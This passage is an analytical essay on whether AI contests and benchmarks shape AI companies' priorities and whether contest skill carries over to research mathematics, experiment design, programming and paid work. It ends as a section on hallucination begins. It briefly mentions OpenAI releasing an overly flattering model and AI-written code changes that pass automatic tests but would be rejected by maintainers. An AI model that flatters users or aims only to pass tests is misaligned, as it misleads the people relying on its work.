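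Shunyu Yao, who helped create the original SWE-bench and worked on OpenAI's agents, thinks choosing what to test is now the main task. He argues in his 2025 essay *The Second Half* that reinforcement learning "finally generalizes", because the same recipe works for software engineering, creative writing, olympiad-level mathematics and using a computer with mouse and keyboard. He therefore expects the field to shift its attention from solving problems to defining them, and evaluation to matter more than training.

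Yao observes that AI has beaten champions at chess and Go and reached olympiad gold without changing the economy much. He blames the difference between tests and real work. In a typical test, the model works alone, while people at work ask questions and get corrected along the way. In a test of 500 tasks, the model also starts each task fresh and gains nothing on the last from having done the others, whereas an employee fixing a company's software for the five-hundredth time would know that software well.

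If Yao is right, the choice of test has a large effect on what AI can do, which is nearly the opposite of the shop-window view. His argument depends on how general the recipe is. Creative writing is the hardest of his examples to reconcile with the verifier's law, because readers disagree about what is good and a program can't settle it. If models improve as readily at writing as at mathematics, companies can choose fairly freely what to pursue. If they don't, new evaluations will reveal models' weaknesses without providing an easy way to fix them.

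### What companies should do if this view is right

The best test would compare skills that are equally easy to check and equally valuable to customers, but only some of which have a famous contest. If contests only follow what can be checked and sold, models should improve at the same rate on all of these skills. If contests drive progress or pull effort away from other work, models should improve faster at the skills that have contests.

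If this view is right, companies will also ignore a prestigious contest when they can't easily check the results or sell the skill. For example, they wouldn't devote much training to winning a major literary prize, even though it would bring them plenty of attention. And when somebody invents an easier way to check a valuable kind of work, companies will start training on it before anyone organizes a contest.

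The shop-window view can also be tested when a contest loses prestige, as the IMO began to after several models earned full marks. If the view is correct, companies should drop olympiad scores from their announcements but keep training on similar problems as long as their models still get some wrong and the training improves something they sell. If companies mainly wanted the medal, they should lose interest in the training too.

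## Evidence on whether contests set the companies' priorities

AI companies don't publish how they divide their training effort between mathematics, programming and everything else, but their release announcements show which results they most want outsiders to see. Baack, Buschek and Bohacek (2026) studied a year of these announcements in *Unsteady Metrics and Benchmarking Cultures of AI Model Builders*.

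### What companies advertised in 2025

The study covers 139 models that 11 developers released in 2025. The developers are Google, OpenAI, Anthropic, Meta, xAI, Alibaba, Baidu, DeepSeek, Mistral, Z.ai and the nonprofit Allen Institute for AI. The researchers read each announcement and recorded the benchmarks it highlighted. A benchmark counted only if the developer named it and gave a score in a main table or figure, according to the page for the study's dataset, *Benchmarking-Cultures-25*. Developers highlighted no benchmarks for 27 of the releases and 231 different ones across the other 112.

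Most of these benchmarks (146, or 63.2%) appeared in only one developer's announcements, and 89 (38.5%) appeared in a single release. AIME 2025 was the most common, appearing in 46.8% of the announcements analyzed. The tenth most common appeared in 24.5%, and the fifteenth in 16.0%. The announcement percentages fit a total of 94, probably because the researchers counted different sizes of the same model as one. On that basis, AIME 2025 appeared in 44 announcements.

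A simple count favors the tastes of developers that release many models. Baack and colleagues therefore ranked benchmarks by a score that also depends on how many developers used them:

popularity = √(number of developers × number of releases)

A benchmark that 9 developers used in 16 releases would score √144 = 12. One that 2 developers used in 32 releases would score only √64 = 8, despite having twice as many mentions. The top 15 by this measure were:

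| Rank | Benchmark | What it contains | From a contest? | Labeled as mathematics in the study? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | AIME 2025 | That year's exam | Yes | Yes |
| 2 | GPQA Diamond | Graduate-level science questions | No | Yes |
| 3 | LiveCodeBench | Problems from programming-contest sites | Yes | No |
| 4 | MMLU-Pro | Harder multiple-choice questions in many subjects | No | Yes |
| 5 | AIME 2024 | That year's exam | Yes | Yes |
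| 6 | MMMU | College-level questions with images | No | Yes |
| 7 | SWE-bench Verified | Repairs to open-source software | No | No |
| 8 | SimpleQA | Short factual questions | No | No |
| 9 | Humanity's Last Exam | Very hard academic questions | No | Yes |
| 10 | MMLU | Multiple-choice questions in many subjects | No | Yes |
| 11= | MATH | American school-competition problems | Yes | Yes |
| 11= | MMMLU | MMLU in other languages | No | Yes |
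| 13= | Aider Polyglot | Programming exercises in several languages | No | No |
| 13= | IF-Eval | Explicit instructions to follow | No | No |
| 15 | HMMT 2025 | The Harvard–MIT Mathematics Tournament, for high-school students | Yes | Yes |

Five of the 15 come from contests, including three of the top five. Other contests appear further down the dataset's list, including Codeforces, China's national mathematical olympiad and the American Mathematics Competitions, whose top scorers qualify for the AIME.

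Contests did well, but GPQA Diamond was almost as popular as AIME 2025. The paper's discussion calls GPQA Diamond the most frequently highlighted benchmark, which contradicts the paper's own figures. Among Western developers, it ranked first and AIME 2025 third. GPQA has no medals or famous past winners, and researchers wrote it partly to study how people can supervise AI on questions they can't easily check themselves. A test evidently doesn't need a contest's prestige to become standard. A program can mark both GPQA and the AIME instantly, which fits the view that companies pursue what they can check.

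Companies also use the same contest scores to advertise different strengths. Only 53.7% of the announcements that highlighted LiveCodeBench presented it as a test of coding. DeepSeek, Mistral and Z.ai have presented it as a test of reasoning, and xAI once listed it under "Cost-efficient Intelligence". Baack and colleagues conclude that highlighted benchmarks work mainly as "flexible narrative devices". If so, a contest score in an announcement is weak evidence of which skill the company was trying to improve.

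### How much of it was mathematics

The 41.7% that the paper gives for mathematics in its "Highlights" column is a share of labels, not of all benchmark mentions. The researchers gave each benchmark one or more labels for the skills it tests, and the top 15 received 24 labels in all: 10 for mathematics (41.7%), 6 for reasoning and knowledge, 3 for coding, 2 for understanding images or sound, and 1 each for factuality, following instructions and performance in several languages. The definitions on the *Benchmarking-Cultures-25* page confirm that the column counts labels, so a benchmark that appears in 44 announcements has no more weight than one that appears in 15.

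The mathematics label is also too broad. It covers GPQA Diamond, which the paper itself breaks down as 47% chemistry, 43% physics and 10% biology, and MMLU-Pro, where about 11% of the questions are in mathematics. Only four of the 15 benchmarks (27%) are entirely mathematical, and all four come from contests: the two AIMEs, MATH and HMMT. Mathematics therefore had a smaller place in the announcements than the 41.7% figure suggests.

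### From mathematics to agents

During 2025, announcements gradually gave less space to mathematics, coding and general knowledge, and more to agentic tasks, in which a model takes many steps with tools. The publication dates of the highlighted benchmarks show a similar change:

| Skill tested | Published in 2023 | Published in 2024 | Published in 2025 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mathematics | 11 | 14 | 8 |
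| Coding | 3 | 9 | 7 |
| Using several tools | 0 | 5 | 7 |
| Planning and carrying out a series of steps | 0 | 0 | 12 |

These figures include only benchmarks that developers highlighted in 2025, so they probably undercount the newest ones. A test published that December had hardly any time to appear in an announcement. The coding row may also be slightly off, because the paper treats SWE-bench Verified as a 2025 benchmark, although OpenAI released it in August 2024. Neither problem would explain the rise in agentic tests, which happened even though newer tests had less time to be highlighted.

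The shift has at least three plausible explanations. The AIME was close to saturated by the end of 2024, so it was becoming less useful for showing off a new model. Companies had also begun selling agents, including Anthropic's Claude Code, and good tests of agents had only recently become available. Because all three changes came at about the same time, one year of announcements isn't enough to separate their effects.

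The companies were also writing more of the tests. Of the people who created the highlighted benchmarks, 43.9% worked in industry and 39.0% in academia. For benchmarks published in 2025, the figures were 49.3% and 33.0%. Developers had fully or partly created 36 of the benchmarks on which they reported their own results, and OpenAI alone highlighted ten of its own. When a company writes a test for something it is already working on, its priorities shape the benchmark, the reverse of what both supporters and critics of contests usually assume.

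### Results that companies seldom report

Baack and colleagues report that none of the 231 benchmarks dealt with safety, bias or other harms. They left out model cards, the technical documents in which companies usually report such tests, because they were studying what companies advertise to the public. Safety scores were therefore missing from the advertising, but the companies may still have tested for safety.

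Stanford HAI's *AI Index Report 2026* (2026), an annual survey of the field, makes a more direct comparison. It lists nine capability benchmarks and nine benchmarks for safety and responsible use, and marks which ones the developers of seven leading models reported. With seven models and nine benchmarks, each table has 63 cells:

| Type of benchmark | Results reported | Possible results | Share |
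|---|---|---|---|
| Capability, such as AIME 2025 and SWE-bench Verified | 36 | 63 | 57% |
| Safety and responsible use, such as tests for social bias and resistance to harmful requests | 5 | 63 | 8% |

Three of the five safety results were for a single model, Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.5.

A company with an empty cell may still have run tests. Stanford HAI notes that the leading companies test for safety internally but rarely report results on shared benchmarks that would let outsiders compare models. It adds that some of these qualities are hard to score across different settings, because a fairness measure designed for hiring may be useless in a clinic. The totals also depend on how the benchmarks are sorted. The AI Index lists SimpleQA, a test of factual accuracy that was the eighth most popular benchmark in the 2025 announcements, under responsible AI.

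*Who Evaluates AI's Social Impacts?* (Reuel, Ghosh and colleagues, 2025), a larger study, reached a similar conclusion about reporting. It examined 186 reports that developers published when they released models and 248 later sources, mostly from outsiders. It checked their coverage of seven subjects, including bias, privacy, environmental impact and the working conditions of people who prepare data and moderate content. Developers' reports were sparse and often superficial, and their coverage of bias and environmental impact was declining. Outside researchers covered bias and harmful content more thoroughly, but they couldn't fill every gap, because only the developer knows what a model cost or where its data came from.

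Reuel and colleagues also interviewed developers, who said that such disclosures had low priority unless they helped get a product adopted or a rule required them. This is unusually direct evidence about companies' priorities, and it suggests that customers and regulators influence them. But the interviews were about what companies disclose, and a company could work hard on privacy while disclosing little about it.

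Contests probably aren't why companies leave out safety scores, since a company can report a bias score alongside its AIME score. The more obvious reason is that a good safety score attracts few customers and a bad one attracts criticism. Contests could still do harm by drawing researchers away from building safety tests. OpenAI learned in 2025 that a missing test can matter, after it released an overly flattering model without a specific test for flattery. But none of these studies compares how much work companies put into contests with how much they put into safety.

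### Which jobs the benchmarks cover

The shift toward agents might have brought benchmarks closer to ordinary work. In *How Well Does Agent Development Reflect Real-World Work?*, Wang, Vijayvargiya and colleagues (2026) compared 43 agent benchmarks, containing 72,342 tasks, with the US labor market, using a government database of the activities involved in 1,016 occupations. Since many of the tasks were repetitive, they sampled 10,288 and had a language model match each one to kinds of work and skills. Two people checked 90 of the matches and agreed with the model about 90% of the time.

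The benchmarks were heavily concentrated in computing and mathematics, mainly programming, which accounts for 7.6% of US employment. Several other fields were almost absent, even though most of their work takes place on computers:

| Field | Share of its work that is digital | Share of benchmark examples |
|---|---|---|
| Management | 88% | 1.4% |
| Architecture and engineering | 71% | 0.7% |
| Law | 70% | 0.3% |

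The benchmarks covered skills just as unevenly. Their tasks mostly involved getting information and working with computers, which together make up 5.5% of employment when the researchers weight each skill by its importance in each job. Few tasks involved dealing with other people, which is part of most jobs. Wang and colleagues attribute the pattern to convenience, since benchmark designers favor work they can describe in a short instruction and check easily.

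The 43 benchmarks are some of the best evidence against blaming contests for what AI companies neglect. Hardly any of them come from contests (MLE-bench, which uses old Kaggle competitions, is an exception), and most have no human champions or medals, yet they also concentrate on programming. If contests were the main cause of this imbalance, it should be weaker among benchmarks that have little to do with them. Ease of checking explains the focus on programming in both contest benchmarks and the others.

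Money explains these priorities less well. If companies and benchmark designers simply followed the largest pools of wages, management would get far more attention, because it is well paid and mostly digital. But programming has other commercial advantages. Programmers adopt new tools readily, and software can help with work in many other fields, as Wang and colleagues acknowledge.

The study counts published benchmark tasks, many of them written by academics, but companies may train on private tasks that look quite different. OpenAI's GDPval, a set of 220 work tasks, is one sign that companies want wider coverage. It covered more skills than any other benchmark in the study and tied with one other for the most kinds of work, even though some of the others have thousands of tasks.

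### Did the contests change what companies did?

The studies so far show which tests are popular, but a contest may be popular because it tests what companies already wanted to work on. Better evidence would be a change in companies' efforts soon after a contest is announced, or soon after models saturate one. It would also help to compare companies that advertised medals with similar companies that didn't, and to have accounts from the people who decide what to train on.

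The clearest change after an announcement involves ARC, François Chollet's set of visual puzzles. Its first Kaggle competition, in 2020, offered $20,000 and drew 913 teams, according to *ARC-AGI-3* (2026), a paper on the test's latest version. In 2024 the new ARC Prize offered more than $1 million and drew 1,430 teams. The prize money grew at least fiftyfold and the number of teams grew 57%, although AI also became far more popular between the two contests. In 2025 only 25 more teams entered, but paper submissions nearly doubled, from 47 to 90.

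In *ARC Prize 2024* (2024), their report on that year's contest, the organizers wrote that they had expected academics, independent researchers and big laboratories to pay more attention to the ARC benchmark, but were surprised that well-funded startups would "change their roadmaps to prioritize beating the benchmark". They knew of at least seven organizations, each with more than $1 million in funding, that were trying to solve ARC.

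In this case, a contest seems to have changed what companies worked on. The case also counts against the shop-window view, because nobody buys solutions to colored-grid puzzles. But the evidence comes from the organizers, who had an interest in showing that their prize mattered, and it concerns startups. A startup with no customers has more to gain from a famous result than Google does, and can change direction more easily. Among the large companies, *ARC Prize 2025* thanks OpenAI, xAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind for working with the organizers that year to verify their systems' scores. These companies evidently wanted scores that outsiders would trust, but we can't tell from this whether they trained their models differently to get them.

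There is no comparable evidence about the olympiads. No public study seems to have measured whether any large company put more effort into mathematics after the IMO Grand Challenge began in 2019 or after XTX Markets announced its $10 million prize in 2023. Nor does any seem to have measured how companies trained their models after the AIME was saturated. The shop-window view predicts that companies kept training on contest problems, but the announcements of 2025 show only that mathematics became less prominent in public.

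### Differences between companies

In February 2025, Anthropic said in its release announcement, *Claude 3.7 Sonnet and Claude Code*, that it had optimized its reasoning models "somewhat less for math and computer science competition problems" and shifted toward tasks that better reflected how businesses use language models. The announcement also introduced Claude Code, the company's programming agent.

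Claude's scores fit this account. It got 61.3% on the 2024 AIME, or 80.0% with extra computing, while xAI's Grok got 83.9% and 93.3%, according to R&D World. On SWE-bench, Claude scored 70.3%, and Anthropic presented its result on the Verified version as the best to date. The explanation is believable because Anthropic was about to sell the skill on which the model did best, although a company with a weaker AIME score has good reason to say that it wasn't trying very hard.

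The statement implies that developers of reasoning models did optimize for contest problems, since otherwise there would have been nothing to reduce. It also treats contests and business tasks as competing for effort, which is what critics mean by crowding out. It is unclear how much a company loses by favoring one kind of task, but it may not be much, because Epoch AI has found that scores on different benchmarks tend to rise together.

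OpenAI and Google advertised their IMO golds in 2025, while Anthropic announced no IMO result that year. In the summer of 2026, Anthropic's Claude Fable 5 scored 41 out of 42 in Cline's test on that year's IMO problems. If Anthropic kept to its policy, a company can reach the top of olympiad mathematics without making it a special priority. But Anthropic may have changed that policy in the intervening year and a half, and it hasn't said how much of its later training used contest problems.

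A proper comparison would need many more companies. OpenAI, Google and Anthropic differ in their customers, computing power and research history as well as in their attitude to medals, so comparing the three can't isolate the effect of any one difference. No such comparison appears to have been published.

### What insiders have said

OpenAI's olympiad researchers say they were a small team that made a short final push, so the medal itself took little of the company's staff time. That doesn't indicate how many contest problems were used to train the models they started from. DeepSeek disclosed more about the contest problems in R1's training data, but it didn't say what data it would have used if nobody had cared about AIME scores.

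Outsiders have less information about AI companies than they did in 2024. The average score on the Foundation Model Transparency Index, which rates how much these companies disclose, rose from 37 in 2023 to 58 in 2024 and then fell to 40 in 2025, Stanford HAI reports. Training data was one of the areas where companies disclosed least. They could do much to show whether contests set their priorities by publishing the share of their reinforcement learning problems that came from contests each year, even if they kept the problems secret.

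## Evidence on whether contest skill carries over to research and work

When AI models get better at contests and at paid work in the same year, it's tempting to conclude that the first improvement caused the second. Some simple arithmetic shows why that could be wrong. Suppose a model's scores break down like this:

contest score = general ability + contest-specific skill

work score = general ability + work-specific skill

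| Stage | General ability | Contest-specific skill | Work-specific skill | Contest score | Work score |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before training | 40 | 20 | 10 | 60 | 50 |
| After training on contest problems | 45 | 35 | 10 | 80 | 55 |
| After separate training on work tasks as well | 45 | 35 | 25 | 80 | 70 |

Contest training raises the contest score by 20 points but the work score by only 5, because most of the gain is in a skill that is useless outside contests. The separate training then adds 15 points at work. Contest training therefore supplied only a quarter of the improvement at work, but anyone who compares just the first and last rows sees both scores rise by 20 and may think that contest skill carried over in full. Contest training can also reduce work-specific skill. If it had done so by 5 points here, the work score in the second row would have stayed at 50.

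Outsiders can see only the last two columns. To estimate the others, they need either statistics on many models or an experiment that changes only the contest training.

### Why benchmark scores rise together

Epoch AI's *Benchmark Scores = General Capability + Claudiness* uses principal component analysis to find the weighted sum of benchmark scores that explains as much of the variation between models as possible. If contest skill had little to do with other skills, no single sum would explain much of that variation.

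One weighted sum of the benchmark scores accounted for about half the variation in them. Every benchmark had a positive weight, and the weights were similar: 0.30 for the science questions in GPQA Diamond, 0.28 for a mock AIME and 0.23 for the software repairs in SWE-bench Verified. A model that was good at contest mathematics was therefore usually good at repairing software too.

A second component was only slightly larger than random data would produce. It gave positive weights to agentic benchmarks, such as The Agent Company (0.42) and OSWorld (0.35), and negative weights to some vision tests and the hardest FrontierMath problems (−0.26). The five models that scored highest on it were all Anthropic's, and the five lowest were all OpenAI's, which explains the "Claudiness" in the title.

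Epoch AI offers two explanations for the large common factor. In a "deep" world, a single ability governs performance on nearly everything, so improving it improves everything. In a "contingent" world, the abilities are separate, but companies work on all of them because customers want them all. The last row of the table above is a contingent case, since most of the improvement at work came from separate training. Epoch AI considers the Claude pattern slight evidence for the contingent view, because Anthropic had concentrated on agentic programming and its models were not exceptional at advanced mathematics.

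In another analysis, Epoch AI measured how closely pairs of benchmarks agree on the ranking of models, where 1 means perfect agreement and 0 means none. The median was 0.79 for pairs in the same category and 0.68 for pairs in different categories, so a mathematics score predicts a programming score almost as well as it predicts another mathematics score.

Much of this agreement may reflect the passage of time. Taller schoolchildren know more words, but only because they tend to be older. Epoch AI gives a similar warning about its own figures, because models released years apart differ on almost any task. In the component analysis, the scores probably also look more uniform than they are, because Epoch AI filled in many missing test results with estimates from similar models.

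### Training on mathematics alone

*Does Math Reasoning Improve General LLM Capabilities?* (Huan, Li and colleagues, 2025) compares two ways of training a model on mathematics. The researchers trained copies of Qwen3-14B-Base, a fairly small model from Alibaba, on mathematics problems, including some from MATH. One copy learned through reinforcement learning with GRPO, the method DeepSeek used for R1, with rewards for correct answers. Another learned to imitate worked solutions written by a larger Qwen model. The researchers then tested both copies on mathematics and on subjects that this training had not covered.

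| Average score on four tests | Before training | After imitation | After reinforcement learning |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mathematics, including the AIME | 27.7 | 49.8 | 53.8 |
| Other reasoning: science, programming, planning and medicine | 30.2 | 45.3 | 51.0 |
| Tasks that need little reasoning, such as following instructions | 45.7 | 21.1 | 53.2 |

(The paper prints 60.0 where the table has 51.0, but the four scores it lists average 51.0.)

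Reinforcement learning added 26 points in mathematics and almost 21 in other reasoning, about four-fifths as much, but one planning test, ACPBench, accounts for much of the second gain. Reinforcement learning raised the ACPBench score from 10.7 to 65.4, and imitation raised it to 68.6. The original model probably failed partly because it didn't know how to respond to such questions, which either kind of training could have fixed. Without ACPBench, the gain in other reasoning is about 9.5 points, a little over a third of the gain in mathematics, which is still substantial transfer.

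The clearest example is in programming, where the reinforcement-learning copy improved from 29.7 to 40.6 on LiveCodeBench after training only on mathematics. But LiveCodeBench's problems come from programming contests, so this is transfer from one kind of contest problem to another.

Imitation made the model much worse at other tasks. Its score for following explicit instructions fell from 69.2 to 42.3, and its score on a test of spotting made-up statements fell from 35.7 to 2.3. Huan and colleagues found that reinforcement learning changed the model's internal workings and choice of words much less than imitation did, probably because reinforcement learning trains a model on its own answers, while imitation trains it on another model's.

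They also tested more than 20 reasoning models released by other developers, and most of those that did well in mathematics did not show similar gains elsewhere. The ones trained by reinforcement learning did better, as in the experiment. This comparison is weaker evidence than the experiment because the models also differed in size and training data.

The experiment shows that training on contest-style mathematics can improve reasoning in other subjects. It doesn't show that contest problems do this better than other problems, because no copy of the model was trained on an equal number of problems from another subject, such as chemistry. It also used only one small model and included no tasks resembling a job. Leading companies train much larger models on many kinds of task at once, which could make transfer either stronger or weaker.

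### From olympiads to unsolved problems

When AI models earned gold-medal scores at the 2025 International Mathematical Olympiad, there were good reasons to doubt that the same skill would help much in research. Olympiad problems have short solutions that somebody already knows, while a research problem may have no solution within reach.

These doubts didn't last long. On 6 October 2026, OpenAI published 722 manuscripts by an unreleased model, with solutions or progress on 372 problems in geometry, algebra, computer science and other subjects. OpenAI had given the model about 4,000 problems, according to TechSpot's *OpenAI publishes 722 AI-generated math papers as researchers challenge its closed model* (2026), so it solved or made progress on about 9% of them. Leading models solve a far higher share of olympiad problems, but these problems were ones mathematicians had not solved.

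OpenAI's *Sharing AI progress in mathematics* reports that the average result took about as much computing as three hours of ChatGPT Pro, then the company's most expensive consumer service. The model therefore didn't need a vast search for each success. However, the figure excludes the computing used to train the model and, apparently, the failed attempts.

OpenAI withdrew three of the manuscripts the next day. A sign error had invalidated an argument in one and a construction that the other two relied on, according to Retraction Watch's *OpenAI withdraws three preprints a day after releasing 722 manuscripts* (2026). None of the three came with code in Lean, the language for computer-checked proofs. About 45% of all the manuscripts did, according to Xena's *…and the proof is checked in Lean* (2026), a blog post for mathematicians who use Lean.

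Lean can guarantee that a proof establishes a particular statement, but a person still has to check that it is the right statement. Xena illustrates this with Fermat's Last Theorem, which holds that aⁿ + bⁿ = cⁿ has no solution in positive whole numbers when n is 3 or more. Someone might write this in Lean for all natural numbers. But Lean counts 0 as a natural number, and 0³ + 0³ = 0³, so that version is false. Lean will accept it as meaningful but reject every attempt to prove it.

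For about 38 of the 290 OpenAI theorems that Xena counts as having Lean code, the code doesn't state the paper's main result. One paper proves Lech's multiplicity conjecture, an algebra problem open since 1960, but its code covers only a corollary. OpenAI had never said that the code covered every main theorem, and it planned to add more.

Ten days after the release, Avigad, Buzzard and colleagues (2026) wrote in *How to Formalize All of Mathematics* that AI had become "remarkably good at proving theorems". Buzzard, who had helped start the IMO Grand Challenge in 2019, also introduced *Lean for the working mathematician* (Taylor, 2026), a guide to checking one's own papers with AI. He wrote there that in 2024 he would probably not have believed a description of mathematical life in 2026.

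In December, OpenAI posted six papers that disprove the smooth four-dimensional Poincaré conjecture, a central problem in topology. The papers construct a space with the topology of a four-dimensional sphere but a different smooth structure, so calculus works differently on it. GeekRadar's *OpenAI’s four-dimensional Poincaré claim hinges on one sphere. What did Lean check?* (2026) reports that Lean accepted the proof of the central counterexample.

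AI models can clearly do research mathematics now, at least when people supply the questions, but it's much less clear how much of that ability comes from olympiad training. Along with the October results, OpenAI published statistics on the problems the model had attempted and ten summaries of its reasoning, but it did not describe the training.

Contest training probably contributed something. Olympiad and research proofs both require a long chain of steps in which a single mistake can ruin the argument, and Huan and colleagues found transfer to much less similar tasks. To measure the contribution, a company would have to train two otherwise identical models, one with contest problems and one without, then give both the same open problems. No company has published the result of such a comparison.

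### Proofs that their authors don't understand

Until recently, anyone who had proved a hard theorem could usually explain it, but the organizers of STOC, one of the leading conferences in theoretical computer science, can no longer assume this. STOC's *Explaining the New Policies* warns that AI makes it much easier to write papers that solve important open problems without understanding the problem, the reasons for studying it or the field. People who write such papers probably couldn't answer questions after a talk or suggest what to study next.

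The program committee, which has 99 members, adopted new rules for the 2027 conference:

- Nobody can be an author of more than five submissions.
- All authors must be human, and reviewers can see their names.
- Submissions are public.
- An author must appear in a 20- to 30-minute video explaining the paper.
- Authors and reviewers can use AI, but authors must disclose any substantial use.

The video is the most direct test of understanding. In its *Author Video Instructions*, STOC asks authors to explain the main ideas behind the proofs, the hardest steps and why the results are interesting. Authors can use AI to help make the slides but not to give the talk. Reviewers don't have to watch the video, but they can reject a paper for a poor talk, whatever the paper's technical merits.

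The STOC committee expected 1,200 to 1,600 submissions, up from about 800 in each of the previous two years, and the conference listed 1,665. Nobody has counted how many were mainly the work of AI, but Feige (2026), in *A track system for handling submissions to competitive TCS conferences*, had already observed in August that conference-quality papers made almost entirely by AI were becoming more frequent.

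STOC's organizers regard the rules as experiments. The rules may keep out some good mathematics by people who explain it badly, and a determined author could rehearse a talk without understanding much of it. But the committee, like the Mathathon's critics, is right to want authors who can explain their proofs. Olympiads never had to test for this separately, because the students had to find the proofs themselves.

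The same gap may appear when AI helps with the checking. Xena describes a computer-checked proof of the classification of finite simple groups. Even the theorem's statement depends on about 5,600 lines of definitions, and the post's author had not met anyone who claimed to have checked them all carefully. *OpenAI maths release* (Constantin, 2026) reports that the mathematicians who advise OpenAI on its releases called the October publication "the beginning, not the completion".

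### Choosing experiments

Experimental researchers have to decide what to try next and what their results mean. Jaffe and Sherburn (2026) called this skill experimental taste and, in *TasteVal*, measured it on eight new AI research tasks, such as selecting training data or making a model resist malicious prompts.

The researchers divided the work between two AI agents to keep taste separate from programming ability. The model under test described experiments and interpreted the results. A second model, the same one in every run, wrote and ran the code. Each run had 40 hours of computing on a single chip. The researchers also recruited 24 human experts, who worked with the same coding model under the same limits, and used the best human attempt on each task for comparison.

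The main measure is the compute multiplier:

compute multiplier = computing the expert needed to reach a score ÷ computing the model needed to reach the same score

If the expert needed 40 hours to reach a certain score and the model needed 20, the multiplier is 2. Anthropic's Claude Opus 5.5, the best model in the October 2026 study, had a multiplier of 2.3. This figure is rough because there were only eight tasks, and its 95% confidence interval runs from 1.15 to 4.37. An average run cost $282, compared with $9,123 for a human expert.

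An older result is more informative about contests because it shows that a model could be very good at contest mathematics without being good at designing experiments. OpenAI's o1 had done well on the AIME, but its compute multiplier was 0.07, meaning that an expert would have needed about three hours of computing to match what o1 achieved in 40. Older models such as o1 often submitted one workable solution and then did little except adjust its settings.

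Since December 2025, the multiplier of the leading models has doubled about every three months, compared with every 14 months before that. Jaffe and Sherburn suggest that companies may not yet be training directly for experimental taste, in which case the improvement is a by-product of other progress. Contest training could have contributed, but so could the programming and agentic training that companies expanded over the same period.

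The models are mainly getting faster at reaching good results. Their final scores, regardless of how much computing they used, have doubled only every 14.6 months, with no sign of acceleration. They were also worse than the experts at judging whether an improvement was real. The best human researchers first repeated the same experiment to measure how much the score varied. A gain of 0.3 points means little if accuracy moves by half a point between runs. Claude Fable 5.1, another leading model, rarely repeated an experiment to check.

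TasteVal still resembles a contest in that the model gets a quick, reliable score after each attempt. When the researchers hid the scoring method on four of the tasks, Claude Opus 5.0's multiplier fell from 1.12 to 0.54, and an older model's fell by a similar proportion. Neither drop is statistically significant with so few tasks, and the comparison is somewhat unfair to the models because the human experts had been able to see their scores. But the results suggest that the models depend on clear feedback, which real research often lacks.

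Jaffe and Sherburn also had an AI model compare 540 of the models' submissions with the published literature to look for new ideas. It found no submission with an important component that was entirely new. The human experts had produced none either. The tasks may not have required new ideas, so this is weak evidence that models can't produce them.

### Choosing what to study

Neither contests nor TasteVal test whether a model can choose a good question, but several other studies do.

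*TASTE* (Baig, Joren and Benton, 2026) asked models which of two proposals for AI safety research was better. Claude Fable 5 agreed with experienced researchers 60% of the time, compared with 50% for random guessing. The researchers would have agreed with one another about 77% of the time, so even a perfect judge could not have scored much higher. Fable 5 scored only 48% when it did little reasoning, so more reasoning helped.

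*IdeaTaste* (November 2026) compares more than 90,000 research proposals written by AI models in four areas of computing with the papers that human researchers went on to publish that year. The models often picked the same problems as people and gave similar reasons for studying them, but they proposed the same methods and plans much less often. Producing up to 17 times as many proposals didn't close the gap. Matching what people did is an imperfect measure of quality, however, because an excellent idea that no human had would count as a miss.

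Models' poor taste in research may reflect a lack of suitable training more than a fixed limit. In *Machines acquire scientific taste from institutional traces*, Gong, Li and Zhou (2026) tested eleven leading models on short research pitches in management, sorted into four levels of quality. The models did barely better than chance, so olympiad problems evidently hadn't taught them this skill. Further training on journals' publication decisions improved their judgment considerably.

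### Software development

AI tools slowed experienced programmers down in a randomized trial in early 2025, although software development ought to be the paid work where contest skill is most useful. METR, a nonprofit that measures what AI systems can do, ran the trial with 16 programmers working on large open-source projects they knew well. The programmers listed 246 real tasks, and METR randomly chose whether they could use AI on each one. They took 19% longer when they could. They had expected AI to save them 24% of their time, and afterward they still believed it had saved 20%.

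That result came from tools that are now obsolete. METR ran a second trial with newer ones and published estimates in February 2026. Programmers who had also taken part in the first trial finished tasks about 18% faster with AI, and new recruits about 4% faster, but both estimates were consistent with no gain. METR thought the true benefit was probably larger, because some programmers no longer wanted to work without AI and withheld the tasks they expected it to help with most.

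METR also reported in March 2026 that software maintainers would reject about half of the AI-written changes that had passed the automatic tests in SWE-bench Verified. METR allowed for maintainers rejecting some human work too. But the models dated from 2024 and 2025, and they could not revise their code in response to comments, as a human programmer normally would.

Contest skill may help a model find a method that works, but programming contests don't prepare it to judge, as a maintainer must, whether a change will cause trouble in a year.

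### Other paid work

OpenAI's GDPval tests a broader range of work. Professionals in 44 occupations wrote tasks based on their own jobs, and other professionals compared AI and human results without knowing which was which. In September 2025 the best model, Claude Opus 4.1, did at least as well as the human professional in 47.6% of comparisons. OpenAI reported 70.9% for GPT-5.2 that December and 83% for GPT-5.4 in March 2026.

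These are large gains on tasks that look nothing like olympiad problems. GDPval is still as convenient as a contest in some ways, because each task comes with instructions and the necessary files, and the model doesn't have to question a client or adapt when plans change.

The Remote Labor Index, from Scale AI and the Center for AI Safety, tested AI agents on 240 projects of the kind clients pay freelancers to do, including architecture, animation and game development. Reviewers judged whether a reasonable client would accept the result. In October 2025 the best agent succeeded on 2.5% of the projects. That figure is far too old to describe current models, but it dates from within weeks of Claude Opus 4.1's 47.6% on GDPval, so two serious attempts to measure paid work produced very different results for the same generation of AI. The freelance projects were longer and often involved several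 kinds of file, and the finished work had to be good enough to deliver.

None of these studies separates the effect of contest training from everything else companies did to their models. GPT-5.4 may be better at office work than GPT-5.2 because its reasoning improved in general, because OpenAI trained it on office tasks, or both. Epoch AI notes that companies are investing heavily in specialized training for particular industries. They would have much less reason to do so if contest training were enough to produce a good accountant or architect, though they might still pay for some extra practice even if skills transferred well.

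## What contest scores leave out about honesty and rule-following

Employers need accountants and engineers to be skilled, but also to admit when they don't know something, reason soundly, object to mistaken instructions and follow the rules. Contest scores are poor measures of these other qualities. An exam graded only on final answers gives a lucky guess the same mark as a careful solution, and supervision keeps most contestants from cheating whether or not they are honest. Researchers have therefore built separate tests of these behaviors, often by altering contest problems.

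### Admitting ignorance

Language models sometimes state invented facts with confidence, which researchers call hallucination. For *Why Language Models Hallucinate* (2025), Kalai, Nachum and colleagues asked DeepSeek-V3 for Adam Kalai's birthday three times, telling it to answer only if it knew. It gave three different dates, all wrong.

Some of these errors begin when a model first learns from text. If a fifth of the birthdays in that text appear only once, Kalai and colleagues expect the model to get at least a fifth of birthdays wrong at that stage. They blame benchmarks for the fact that later training doesn't teach models to admit such gaps. Suppose a right answer earns 1 point, "I don't know" earns 0, and a wrong answer costs a penalty. If the model's chance of being right is p, then:

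expected score from answering = p − (1 − p) × penalty

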